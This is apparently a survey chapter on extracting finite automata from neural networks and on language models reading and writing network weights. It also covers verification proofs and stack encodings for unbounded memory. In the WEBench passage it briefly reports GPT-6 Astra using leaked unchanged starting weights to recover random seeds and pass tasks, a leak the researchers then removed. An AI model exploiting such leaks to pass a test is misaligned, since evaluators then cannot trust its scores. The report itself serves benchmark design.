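Recent work covers networks that a plain DFA over a small alphabet can't describe. When the inputs are measurements such as temperatures, almost every input is new, so symbols in a prefix tree would almost never repeat. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label transitions with intervals of numbers instead of symbols. Merging two transitions replaces their intervals with one that covers both. They rewrote the Tomita grammars for decimal numbers between −10 and 10, so that the fourth, for example, forbids three negative numbers in a row. Their automata matched the networks on all the test strings and had the same sizes as the originals.

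The user has to divide the inputs into classes beforehand, though. In this benchmark the two classes are negative numbers and the rest, which reduces the infinite alphabet to two letters. If the classes are too coarse, the method can sometimes detect it, because the network gives different outputs for two sequences made up of the same classes in the same order. The user still has to find good classes for a network whose inputs are unfamiliar.

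Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, extract transducers for tasks including inflection, such as turning "run" plus tags for the third person singular into "runs". They cluster hidden states but resolve conflicts as Weiss and colleagues do, by splitting any cluster whose members lead to different next states on the same input. To aid extraction, they train the network to predict an output at every step instead of a single output at the end, and they add a penalty that limits how far the recurrent update can separate similar hidden states.

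Their results include 22 languages for which linguistics students had written transducers by hand, a job that takes an expert about forty hours per language. The extracted transducers equalled the handwritten ones in Cebuano (86.5% of forms correct) and Tajik (93.8%), but fell far short in Tagalog (38.3% against 77.8%). They beat the classical learning algorithm OSTIA, which merges states without a network, in every language except Swahili. They did less well on spelling-to-sound conversion and old spellings. Ginn and colleagues suspect that the correct output in these tasks often depends on later letters, which a network reading from left to right hasn't seen yet.

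Transformers have no hidden state that passes from step to step, so an extraction method has to find a substitute. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the attention mechanism, which averages information from earlier symbols with weights that depend on the current one. For a fixed current symbol, a recurrent network can compute this average by keeping a running total of the weights and a running average. (The paper's formula for the output divides by the total one time too many.) A one-layer transformer over a finite alphabet therefore amounts to a recurrent network that keeps one such pair for each possible current symbol.

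They then approximate the recurrent network by a weighted automaton, using a *Hankel matrix*. This is the L\* table with a row for every string and a column for every continuation, and its rank is the number of states a weighted automaton needs. In the no-11 table, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the three kinds of row start with (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the rank is 2. The two states correspond to the two units of the linear network that represents q3 by the zero vector. In practice the method has to limit the matrix to strings up to some length, and the matrix grows quickly with that length. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 2.5 billion rows for the strings of length two, so the procedure as published suits only small alphabets.

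Queries work on any architecture, because they need only verdicts. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use them to extract grammars for nested structures such as brackets, from transformers among others. They replace the search through hidden states with random sampling. At the i-th equivalence query they test

n = (1/ε)( ln(1/δ) + i ln 2 )

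random trees, each of which encodes a string. With probability at least 1 − δ, they then never accept an automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such trees. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that takes 369 trees at the first query and 993 at the tenth. The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the trees come from, so errors on rare strings can remain.

An earlier method for such grammars rejected every badly nested string without running the network on it, so it always produced a proper grammar, even if the network accepted unbalanced brackets. Da Silva and Yovine ran the network on those strings too. For one transformer trained on brackets, the automaton grew from 2 states to as many as 53, and the extra states described strings that the earlier method had rejected automatically.

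### Whether the automaton belongs to the network

That example is a mild illustration of a general objection to extraction. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that an extracted automaton can reflect how the observer divides the hidden space and reveal little about the network. He gave two reasons.

The first is that nearby hidden states may lead to different outputs later. Two states of an automaton are the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible continuation, whereas a cell groups vectors because they are close together now. Kolen built a network of three units whose output depends on the sign of the first unit, and started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points gave different outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network can occupy. Smaller cells only delay this spreading. The extracted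 machine then appears to choose its next state at random, although the network is deterministic.

Kolen's other reason is that the observer can change the apparent complexity of a system. He imagined an observer who notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a turning wheel is on the left or the right. For wheels turning at many different speeds, the notes form runs of r's and l's of nearly equal length, and recognizing this language requires a stack. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the runs come in threes and one stack is no longer enough, although the wheels haven't changed.

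This second argument is weaker against a network that accepts or rejects strings. The network's accept-or-reject outputs are fixed, so an extracted automaton either matches them or doesn't, whereas the wheel has no output until someone decides how to measure it. The first argument is more serious, and extraction can mislead even when the network's behaviour isn't chaotic.

At H = 3, the no-11 network wrongly rejects the string 01, and after 20 symbols it rejects everything. The grid method with two intervals per unit still returns the correct three-state automaton, because it reaches the three cells by the strings "", 1 and 11, before the leak has grown, and explores each cell only once. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the same effect in trained networks, where it can be possible to extract the correct automaton even though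 the network fails on long strings.

This helps someone who wants the automaton and will discard the network, a use Kolen accepts. Ginn and colleagues work this way, since they judge their transducers on new words rather than by fidelity to the network. But the extracted automaton is wrong as an account of what the network does.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation robustly must organise its hidden space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. The textbook page *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* describes this geometrically. Each automaton state has its own closed region of hidden vectors, and the regions don't overlap. Each region has a non-empty interior, so it is more than a set of isolated points. From any vector in a region, the network gives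 the same outputs as the automaton does from the matching state.

"Robustly" means that the network stays correct when noise, such as rounding error, disturbs its hidden state at every step. This requirement limits the number of states the network can have. Suppose noise can shift each unit by up to 0.05. Every vector the network can reach is then surrounded by a cube of possible vectors. The cubes of two different automaton states can't overlap, because a vector in both would have to lead to two different verdicts on the same continuation. If the network has three units with values between 0 and 1, at most 1,331 such cubes fit, so it can have at most 1,331 distinct states. Robustness also rules out Kolen's spreading cloud wherever the spread would change a verdict.

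Casey drew the corollary that networks with noisy hidden states can perform only finite-state computations. His proof mistakenly relied on a more general version of the theorem than the one he had stated. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) states the more general version and proves the corollary from it.

According to Tiňo and colleagues, Casey also proved that if a network is robust and correct on all strings, some finite grid is fine enough to keep the regions apart. The theorem doesn't establish how fine the grid must be. It answers Kolen's objection for such networks, but a perfect test score doesn't show that a trained network is one of them.

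### Testing an extracted automaton

An automaton meant to explain a network must agree with the network, including its mistakes. The H = 3 example shows that this differs from agreeing with the language the network was supposed to learn. Testing on long random strings would not reveal the difference, since nearly all of them contain "11". On a sample of long strings, half of which the automaton accepts, agreement drops to 50%.

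A search for counterexamples should supplement such a sample. Trying every short string takes little compute and would catch the H = 3 network's error on 01. The search by Weiss and colleagues can find errors on longer strings that random sampling misses, and it works with any extraction method because it needs only a minimal automaton to compare with the network. If the search finds no counterexample, the automaton has passed a hard test, but its equivalence to the network remains unproved.

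The verdicts alone don't show whether the network tracks the same states internally. To test that, one can run both machines on new strings and check whether the network's hidden vector predicts the automaton's current state, a measurement Michalenko and colleagues made with decoders. The H = 3 network would fail this test on 101010101. The test is most informative when the extraction method uses only verdicts, as L\* does. Clustering and state merging already group the vectors by similarity, which partly guarantees a good match on the strings used for extraction.

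The hidden vectors sometimes allow a proof by the range method of Carrasco and colleagues, which checks that every symbol takes each state's whole region into the next state's region. The cells of the two-interval grid fail this test even at H = 8 because they include vectors the network never reaches, such as (0.51, 0.49, 0.49), where reading a 1 turns on the q3 unit instead of q2.

Narrower regions pass the test if a unit counts as on above 0.95 and off below 0.05. After one more symbol, a unit that should be off outputs at most g(8 × (0.1 − 0.5)) = 0.04, and the one that should be on outputs at least g(8 × (0.95 − 0.05 − 0.5)) = 0.96. Both outputs fall within the regions, and the response unit is always on the correct side of 0.5, so the extracted automaton is correct for strings of every length. In a trained network with hundreds of units, the regions can have any shape, and finding ones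 that pass is much harder than extracting the automaton.

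## Why written networks are easier to read than trained ones

Written networks have several properties that could each make them easier to read. Every automaton state has its own unit, the weights take only a few different values, and each unit is almost fully on or off. The reader may also know the automaton already, having set the weights or seen the transition table. To find out which property matters, one can alter a written network so that it loses some of them but still accepts the same strings, and then see how much of the automaton a reader can recover.

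### Shuffling, rescaling and mixing the units

*Shuffling* reorders the units. Every weight keeps its value but moves to a new row and column. In a shuffled no-11 network, each state still has its own unit, but a unit's position no longer shows which state it stands for. Three short strings are enough to identify the units. The unit that is on before the first symbol stands for q1, the one that is on after 1 stands for q2, and the one that is on after 11 stands for q3.

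*Rescaling* works on units that output max(0, z), known as *ReLU* units. If someone multiplies such a unit's starting value, bias and incoming weights by 5, its output also grows by a factor of 5, and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 cancels the change. In Minsky's layout for the no-11 automaton, all weights are 0 or 1 and every bias is −1. Suppose someone rescales unit (q1,0) by 5 and unit (q2,1) by 0.3. The weight from the first to the second changes from 1 to 0.3/5 = 0.06, and the weight back changes from 1 to 5/0.3 = 16.7. But the two biases are now −5 and −0.3, so a reader can take the factors from there, divide them out and recover the zeros and ones. (Sigmoid units don't allow this disguise, because their output doesn't grow in proportion to their input.)

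*Mixing* replaces each unit by a weighted sum of several units. A linear network allows any invertible mixture. For example, the codes for q1, q2 and q3 could change from one-hot to (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The two matrices of the linear no-11 network then become:

```
         1    0    0               0.5 −0.5  0.5
A₀  =  −0.5  0.5  0.5      A₁  =   0.5  0.5  0.5
        0.5  0.5  0.5               0    1    0
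```

No unit represents a state any more, because each is on in two of the three states, and no weight represents a transition. But the hidden vector still takes only three values, so a reader can recover the complete transition table in six steps by starting from (1, 0, 1) and applying both symbols to each new vector.

A reader who can run the network can thus still recover the set of hidden vectors and the transitions between them under all three disguises. Having few distinct weight values is mostly a convenience. Having one unit per state lets a reader get the rules directly from the weights, without running the network. Saturation keeps the set of vectors small and well separated. In the no-11 network at H = 3, the vectors for a single state drift from step to step until they no longer identify the state.

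van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, make a related point about networks in general. The weights are a complete but poor description, because swapping two neurons changes the weights and leaves the algorithm as it was.

Disguising a network's weights does not remove what the reader already knows about its specification, because that knowledge is separate from the network. Testing how this knowledge affects the reading requires a reader who has never seen the specification.

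### What training produces instead

Nobody assigns units to states in a trained network, so its hidden vectors may not form an automaton. In the roughly 500 networks that Michalenko and colleagues studied, the vectors formed one only approximately. They decoded well to small groups of automaton states but less well to single states.

The groups often made sense. In a network trained on simple email addresses, the first two states to merge both read a run of the letters a to d, at different places in the address. In a network trained on dates, states that stood for the same position in the string tended to merge. A network that is right on every string can't give two states of the minimal automaton the same vector, so either the merged states lie close together without coinciding or the network makes mistakes on some strings. In both cases, someone who found only the groups would recover an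 automaton that accepts strings it should reject.

Noise during training can make the states much cleaner. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained first-order networks with 20 units whose outputs range from −1 to 1. At every step, they added noise to each unit's input in proportion to the unit's previous output. A unit passes on much less of this noise when its output is near −1 or 1, where its activation curve is flat, than when it is near the middle of its range, so training pushed the units towards −1 or 1. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed units that the task didn't need towards 0, where the noise also vanished.

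On the third Tomita language, only four of the 20 units stayed active, and the hidden vectors formed eight tight clusters. Each symbol moved all the vectors in a cluster to the same next cluster. Minimising the resulting eight-state automaton gave the correct one, which has five states because the input also included a symbol that separates strings. Another network learned to add numbers in base 4. It used six units, and only one fed back into the others, presumably to store the carry.

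The training strings had at most 100 symbols, but the networks stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million. When the researchers pushed the hidden vector out of its cluster, it returned within a few steps. These tests used small, simple tasks and don't prove stability, but they show that training can produce saturated units and a small set of hidden vectors. The eight clusters were on/off patterns over four units, so training didn't produce one unit per state.

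van Rossem and Saxe studied how such states form. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on parity, using all strings of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data by counting nearly identical hidden vectors as one state. At first the network had few states and its outputs were random. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorising them. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite. At that moment the error on longer strings dropped too, at every length the researchers tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

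Their explanation for the mergers is that a network's output changes smoothly with its hidden vector. If two strings need the same outputs and the network is already right about one of them, moving the other's vector closer also improves its output. In their simplified model, two strings merge if they require the same output after every continuation in the training data and if

N × G^(n − m) > C

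where N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. G is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances between hidden vectors. Smaller starting weights make G smaller. If G is 0.5, each symbol added to the strings doubles the left side, so long strings merge before short ones. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment did agree on every continuation.

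With too little data or large starting weights, the mergers don't begin. The network then keeps its tree and does no better than chance on strings of length 100, although it classifies every training string correctly. Even a successful network keeps redundant states, because many pairs of short strings never merge. The parity network ended with far more than the two states it needed, and only minimisation reduced them to two. Random regular languages gave similar results.

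A trained recurrent network can therefore end up, like a written one, with a finite set of hidden vectors and definite transitions between them. But nobody chose how those vectors encode the states, and many of them may represent the same state.

### Language models as readers

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model can read and write the weights of small neural networks without training them, which they called *weight-space programming*. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) describes the best-known result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network of 20,486 weights that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a trained network of the same architecture. The trained network was probably a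 weak baseline, since other researchers have trained networks to score 679, though perhaps under different conditions.

Such models are useful as test readers because researchers can control what information the models get about a network and repeat the test many times. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, WEBench. It has 210 tasks in 56 families, covering ten operations such as building, repairing, compressing and diagnosing a network. In most families, the tasks get harder step by step in one respect. Each task has at least three instances, usually with different networks.

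GPT-6 Astra tried each instance once, in a fresh conversation. It could write and run programs to analyse the weights, but it could run a network at most 50 times and could not train or fit anything. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded instances that a fixed set of simple methods could solve or whose files revealed the answer. They counted a miss as a failure only if someone had shown that a permitted method solves that instance. By this scoring, the model passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83%.

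GPT-6 Astra passed all 478 instances with written weights, including some whose networks had been through two of the disguises described above. One family of 40 instances started from recurrent ReLU networks of 40 to 52 units, each containing a small state machine, two linked counters, a delay line and memory cells. The generator then shuffled and rescaled the units. The model received the weights and a short description of the kinds of parts inside, and had to rewrite each network as a GRU, a recurrent network whose gates control how much of the old state it keeps. The outputs had to match at every step for up to 1,048,576 steps, although a permitted run covered only 4,096.

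In another family of problems, it had to find the exact cycle length of four outputs in a recurrent network of 23 units. It rescaled the units so that every weight was a whole number, recognised pairs of units as counters, and calculated when the counters' cycles would coincide. One answer was 26,966,815,349,760 steps. It solved all 20 instances without running a network.

Mixing did not prevent success in a third family, where GPT-6 Astra had to merge two partly trained GRUs. Each GRU had 64 units, about 48 of which behaved almost linearly. In the instance that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, the signals of the two GRUs' 96 almost linear units varied in only 15 or 16 independent directions. The model found these directions from the weights, stored the shared signals once, and passed all 70 instances.

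Written networks are still hard for some models to read. In Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's comparison, all five commercial models passed on all nine written-weight instances, while three open-weight models together passed 3 of 27 attempts.

### State machines that GPT-6 Astra wrote

Case S13 of WEBench is the same problem that Minsky and later Omlin and Giles solved by hand. The model receives a state machine as a table and must write a recurrent ReLU network that outputs 1 for words of bits that the machine accepts and 0 for words it rejects. The machines have 5 to 14 states and the words have 8 to 16 bits. The task fixes the network's size, at 31 units in the smallest version.

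The network receives all the bits at once, scrambled in a known way, so GPT-6 Astra first unscrambled them and then stored them in a chain of units that shifts them one place per step. For the machine itself, it arrived at Minsky's layout, with two units per state, one for each possible value of the last bit read. The only difference is that a single input x carries the next bit. A unit for the bit 1 has a weight of 1 from x and a bias of −1, as in Minsky's table, while a unit for the bit 0 has a weight of −1 from x and no bias.

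The output had to be within 10⁻⁷ of the right answer on every possible word, up to 65,536 of them. In most instances the model calculated a limit on the rounding error instead of running its network before submitting it. Each state unit feeds two others, one for each symbol, so in the worst case an error doubles at every step. For one machine with 14 states and 16-bit words, the calculated limit was 3.55 × 10⁻⁸ and the largest measured error was 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

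All 25 scored instances passed, as did all 15 in a second family that allowed only one step per bit. The test covered every word of the lengths in question, so these networks are correct for those lengths. The error calculation wouldn't extend to long strings, because about 24 more doublings would take the limit past one half. If the bits arrived as exact zeros and ones, they wouldn't need rounding and the length wouldn't matter.

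Case S13 tests writing rather than reading, since the model receives no weights. The 478 instances evidently include S13, so the perfect score on written weights does not measure reading alone.

### Trained weights or unseen data

Of GPT-6 Astra's 243 failures, 241 were on trained weights. (The other two were in a family where it had to write a photo classifier from the names of the classes alone.) This looks like strong evidence that trained networks are harder to read. But most of the trained networks classify photographs, and in most of those tasks the right answer depended on how the network behaves on photographs that the model never received. The benchmark's totals separate the two factors:

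| Weights | Answer does not depend on unseen data | Answer depends on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 0 of 478 failed | no such instances |
| Trained | 15 of 241 failed (6%) | 226 of 735 failed (31%) |

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani acknowledge that the two effects can't be fully separated because one cell is empty. The best available comparison for the weights themselves is 0% against 6%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 12% for the second figure. Even that gap depends on how they sorted the tasks. In a second count that assigns six borderline families differently, trained weights without unseen data account for only 2 failures in 261 instances, less than 1%.

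The failures therefore happened mostly because behaviour on missing data is hard to predict. That doesn't mean the trained networks are readable, because few of these tasks required a full explanation of what a network computes.

Two of the photo tasks show why exact properties help. In both, GPT-6 Astra had to merge two classifiers, and it tried to simplify them by treating some ReLU units as always on, which makes them linear. In one family, many units had only non-negative weights and biases and received only non-negative inputs, so they could never switch off. GPT-6 Astra identified this from the weights and passed all 70 instances. In the other family, the weights did not show whether units were always on, so it judged them by their activity on artificial images it had generated. One merged network lost 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points of accuracy on its two groups of photographs. All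 83 units it had treated as always on received negative inputs on real photographs, and restoring their ReLU removed the loss.

A newer model has already narrowed the gap. On 15 photo instances chosen because GPT-6 Astra did badly on them, GPT-6 Astra passed one and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14. Choosing instances this way exaggerates any successor's improvement, but the change is still large.

A direct comparison would require writing one network for a function, training another of the same architecture until their outputs match, and asking the same questions about both. WEBench has no such pairs. Goworek and colleagues' study of Breakout comes closer.

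### Replication and doubts

Goworek and colleagues repeated the Breakout experiment three times, and the new networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out memorization, they also asked for networks that play the game mirrored or upside down. These networks averaged 515, but a network written for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

Written networks have far fewer non-zero weights than trained ones, and those weights are much larger. The original post's written Breakout network has only 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486 and uses 6 of its 32 first-layer units, while a trained network uses nearly all its weights. A typical non-zero weight has a size of 10 or 30 in the written networks, depending on which model wrote them, and 0.08 in a trained network.

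Two language models then translated a Breakout network written by GPT-6 Astra into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. The two translations also describe the same mechanism. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Nothing in the network connects to the bricks, so they don't affect its moves.

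The translation also worked when the readers knew nothing about the game. They inferred from the weights that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid, and wrote programs that matched the network on every board. This is the best evidence that a reader doesn't need to know the designer's answer. But the readers had much in common with the designer, since one was the same model and the other was a similar one.

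The same study shows that saturated units can make the translation into rules exact for more inputs. GPT-6 Astra's network has second-layer units with weights of 200 to 1,000. These units always switch fully on or off, so the Python program is correct even for boards that can't occur in the game. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network with a similar plan but used weights of ±3 in those units, so its translation is exact only for boards that can occur.

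The results were much weaker for trained networks. Both models named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and scrambling the weights within each matrix reduced their success to chance. But for networks trained on three newly designed games, GPT-6 Astra mostly recovered where objects appear on the board and missed how the game works, such as which action does what. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the games and the questions differed.

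*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested more directly how much a reader's prior knowledge contributes. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the weights of trained image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, without tools or any mention of the dataset. The model was good at local arithmetic. For example, it worked out from one layer's stored statistics that a network had stopped after about three training updates.

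The model was much worse at identifying what the networks had learned. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs, which doesn't change the computation. The model still found the four outputs that belong together, but it named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order and misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

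Ahmed concludes that this kind of reading is local arithmetic combined with assumptions about familiar datasets. His evidence fits this, but it comes from one model and mostly single runs, and nobody could follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. GPT-6 Astra could run programs in WEBench, so his result doesn't explain away its successes there, but it does show that a correct description is weak evidence of reading when the reader could have guessed it.

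### Proofs about written networks

Written weights are often small whole numbers, which makes exact proofs about them easy. Computers store most network values in a 32-bit format called *float32* and round whatever doesn't fit. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi et al., 2026) gives a condition under which no rounding takes place. The numbers in a layer are first expressed as multiples of a suitable small step. If the absolute values of everything entering a network unit, counted in these steps, never add up to more than 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), every intermediate result is exact, in whatever order the computer adds. In Minsky's network for the no-11 automaton, the sum is at most 3.

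Testing every input then proves the network correct, and for a recurrent network, this requires only a search through its reachable hidden states. For the no-11 network, the search starts at (q1,0), tries both symbols at each new vector, and finds four vectors in total. All eight steps are correct, which proves that the network is correct on strings of every length.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this and related methods on 15 networks written by a language model and proved 12 of them exact, with each proof taking about a minute or less. One is a recurrent network that finds genes in DNA. It has three reachable recurrent states, and the proof covers DNA of any length. Another checks 16-digit card numbers and is correct on all 10¹⁶ of them.

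The proofs also show where a network stops working. The researchers calculated that their shortest-path network is exact only up to a distance of 4,096. On a chain of steps of length 5, it should therefore fail at step 820, at a distance of 4,100, and it did.

A written network is easier to verify because its weights take only a few distinct values. Rescaling a unit by 0.3 would leave the network's function unchanged in exact arithmetic, but a computer can't store 0.3 exactly. The simple proof then no longer applies, and one has to calculate error limits layer by layer. A trained network usually has this problem in every weight. Its reachable hidden vectors may also never repeat exactly, and then the search doesn't end and the proof has to cover whole regions of vectors.

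### Written networks as test cases

Researchers can check an interpretability method's explanation of a written network against the network's known design, but they usually have no independent account of how a trained network works. David Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr to make such checks possible. It compiles programs in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by language models could provide more varied test cases based on more realistic tasks, though researchers would still have to establish their relevance to trained networks.

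Designers make mistakes, so a written network still needs to be checked against its specification. One of the networks in *Spec2Weights* calculated the day of the week, but the language model that designed it set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so its answer for every date was off by a day. An interpretability method that described this network correctly would not have matched the specification. The same applies to the no-11 network at H = 3, which was written from the right table but does not follow it. A proof that the network matches its specification rules out such errors.

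A method that fails on a verified written network has a fault. Success is less informative, because the method may rely on properties that trained networks lack. For example, a method that looks for a single active unit in each state would work perfectly on the Omlin and Giles encoding but find nothing in Oliva and Lago-Fernández's network, where eight clusters are spread across four units.

Researchers can reduce this problem by disguising the test networks through shuffling, rescaling and mixing. The right answer is still known, but a method can no longer succeed by inspecting single units or looking for round numbers. Adding redundant copies of states would imitate what van Rossem and Saxe found after training. The specification should also be new, so that neither the method nor its user can guess it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 specifications with random tables for this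 reason.

The weight files can also leak information about how they were generated. In early versions of some WEBench tasks, training had left part of the random starting weights unchanged. On 15 instances, GPT-6 Astra used these unchanged weights to recover the random seed and regenerate the original weights. In one of these tasks, it passed four of five instances before the researchers removed the leak and none of five afterward.

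An automaton written into a network has a short exact description even when it is well disguised, but a network trained on photographs or text may not have one. When Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits, its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same architecture. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%. For tasks where nobody can yet write a good network, a method for reading networks that succeeds on written ones has to be confirmed on trained ones by other means, such as predicting how a change to the weights will alter the output and then making the change.

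## What cannot be written in or read back

Some rules don't fit into a finite automaton of any size. The standard example is checking that brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. A DFA with 1,000 states can't do this. There are 1,001 strings consisting of 0 to 1,000 opening brackets, so at least two of them must lead to the same state, for example those with 400 and 700 brackets. Adding 400 closing brackets to each balances the first string but not the second, yet the DFA ends in the same state for both, so it must accept both or reject both. The same argument works for any number of states, and fails only if the depth has a limit.

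A machine can match one kind of bracket by counting, but to match two kinds, ( and [, it must also store their order, which takes a stack. A finite automaton with one stack is a *pushdown automaton*. With two stacks, it can do everything a *Turing machine* can. A Turing machine is the standard model of a general-purpose computer, and it reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. One stack holds the tape to the left of the current position, and the other holds the rest.

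### A stack in the digits of one number

A recurrent network has a fixed number of units, so any unlimited memory has to be in the activations. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) showed how to keep a whole stack in one unit. Each unit computes σ(z), which equals z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it.

The unit's value v is a fraction in base 4 with one digit per open bracket, newest first. The digit is 1 for ( and 3 for [, and an empty stack is 0. If a is 0 for ( and 1 for [, the operations are:

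- Push: v becomes (v + 2a + 1)/4.
- Read the top: a = σ(4v − 2).
- Pop: v becomes 4v − 2a − 1.
- Test for an empty stack: σ(4v) is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 if not.

Reading the string ([( and then a closing round bracket gives:

| Step | Calculation | v | v in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0 | 0 |
| push ( | (0 + 1)/4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| push [ | (0.25 + 3)/4 | 0.8125 | 0.31 |
| push ( | (0.8125 + 1)/4 | 0.453125 | 0.131 |
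| pop | 4 × 0.453125 − 1 | 0.8125 | 0.31 |

Before the pop, the network reads the top as σ(4 × 0.453125 − 2) = σ(−0.1875) = 0, so the most recent open bracket is round and matches the closing one.

Ordinary binary digits would not work. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm explain in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) that 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same binary number, so two different endless tapes would have the same code. Reading the first binary digit would also require a sudden jump from 0 to 1, which a continuous unit can't make. With the digits 1 and 3, every stack with ( on top has a value from 0.25 to 0.5, and every stack with [ on top has a value from 0.75 to 1. The unit that reads the top can therefore rise gradually from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.75.

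The network should pop only when its control automaton calls for it. Multiplying the pop by a control signal c would do this, but first-order networks can only add. Siegelmann and Sontag use

new v = σ( σ(4v − 2a + 3c − 4) + σ(v − c) )

If c is 1, the second term is 0 and the first is 4v − 2a − 1, which is the pop. If c is 0, the first term is 0 and v stays as it was. Jordan Pollack's earlier design used products, which he conjectured were necessary.

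Siegelmann and Sontag's network can simulate any Turing machine, and 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal one, which can run any program. Bournez and colleagues use a narrower network, which needs only four units per layer but possibly many layers, and apply it repeatedly to its own output.

### Running out of digits

Each push adds one base-4 digit, or two bits. Float32 keeps 24 significant bits, so it can store 12 brackets exactly, while float64 keeps 53 and can store 26. When a float32 stack holds 12 brackets and the network pushes a [, rounding deletes the oldest bracket if it is a (. If the oldest bracket is a [, the value rounds up, which loses that bracket and also corrupts the next digit.

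Small errors also grow, because every pop multiplies them by 4. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.256 after four pops, which is wider than the gap between the two kinds of bracket. The sigmoid networks for finite automata avoid this by pushing each activation back towards 0 or 1. A stack unit can't do the same, because that would erase the small differences that encode the older brackets.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) presents software that turns a Turing machine's table into network weights without training. One version, a recurrent network after Siegelmann and Sontag, uses a single layer per step. It encodes two stacks in base 40, so each pop multiplies the rounding error by 40, and Bates calculates that float64 allows only nine reliable pops. When the network matches brackets, one stack holds the unread input and loses a symbol at every pop, so the network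 can handle only strings of about eight brackets, however shallow the nesting. A four-layer version in base 4 is more stable.

The library also builds a transformer that avoids this problem. It records each step of the computation as a new vector of zeros and ones, and uses attention to look up the last symbol written at the current tape position. All values are exact in float32. Its memory is the growing list of vectors, and the designer has to fix the maximum number of steps beforehand because each vector must have room for the step number in binary.

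### Putting the stack somewhere else

Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, give the stack its own units. Each position in the stack has one unit per kind of symbol, and the weights of the control network correspond directly to the rules of a pushdown automaton. At every step, the control network outputs a push strength p and a pop strength r. Each stack unit then computes

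new value = g( H(s − ½) ), with s = p × (value one place above) + r × (value one place below) + (1 − p − r) × (own value)

where g is the sigmoid and H the rule strength. With p = 1 the contents move down, with r = 1 they move up, and with both at 0 they stay.

This is the same sigmoid correction that keeps a written automaton stable. Suppose that, at H = 8, the network pushes a symbol of value 0.98 into an empty place of value 0.02, but with a strength of 0.95 instead of 1. The sum s is 0.932 and the new value is 0.969. After one idle step the value rises to 0.977, so the error has almost disappeared.

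*A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (2020), a later version of the same work, describes an older kind of continuous stack that had no such correction and stored blocks of variable thickness. If the network pushes a block of thickness 0.9 and then pops 0.8, a slice of 0.1 remains. After ten such pairs, the slices add up to a full symbol that hides the real top of the stack.

Stogin and colleagues prove that, for a large enough H, the state units and the stack units stay within any chosen small distance of their ideal values on strings of every length. But the number of units grows in proportion to the capacity of the stack. Storing two kinds of bracket to a depth of 1,000 takes 2,000 units, and a string with deeper nesting overflows the stack. With any fixed capacity, the whole network is again a finite automaton.

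An alternative is to keep unlimited memory outside the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trains a small network to control a head that reads and writes on an unbounded grid. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves the head. Its hidden state is updated linearly, with one matrix per symbol, and this kind of update can carry out any DFA.

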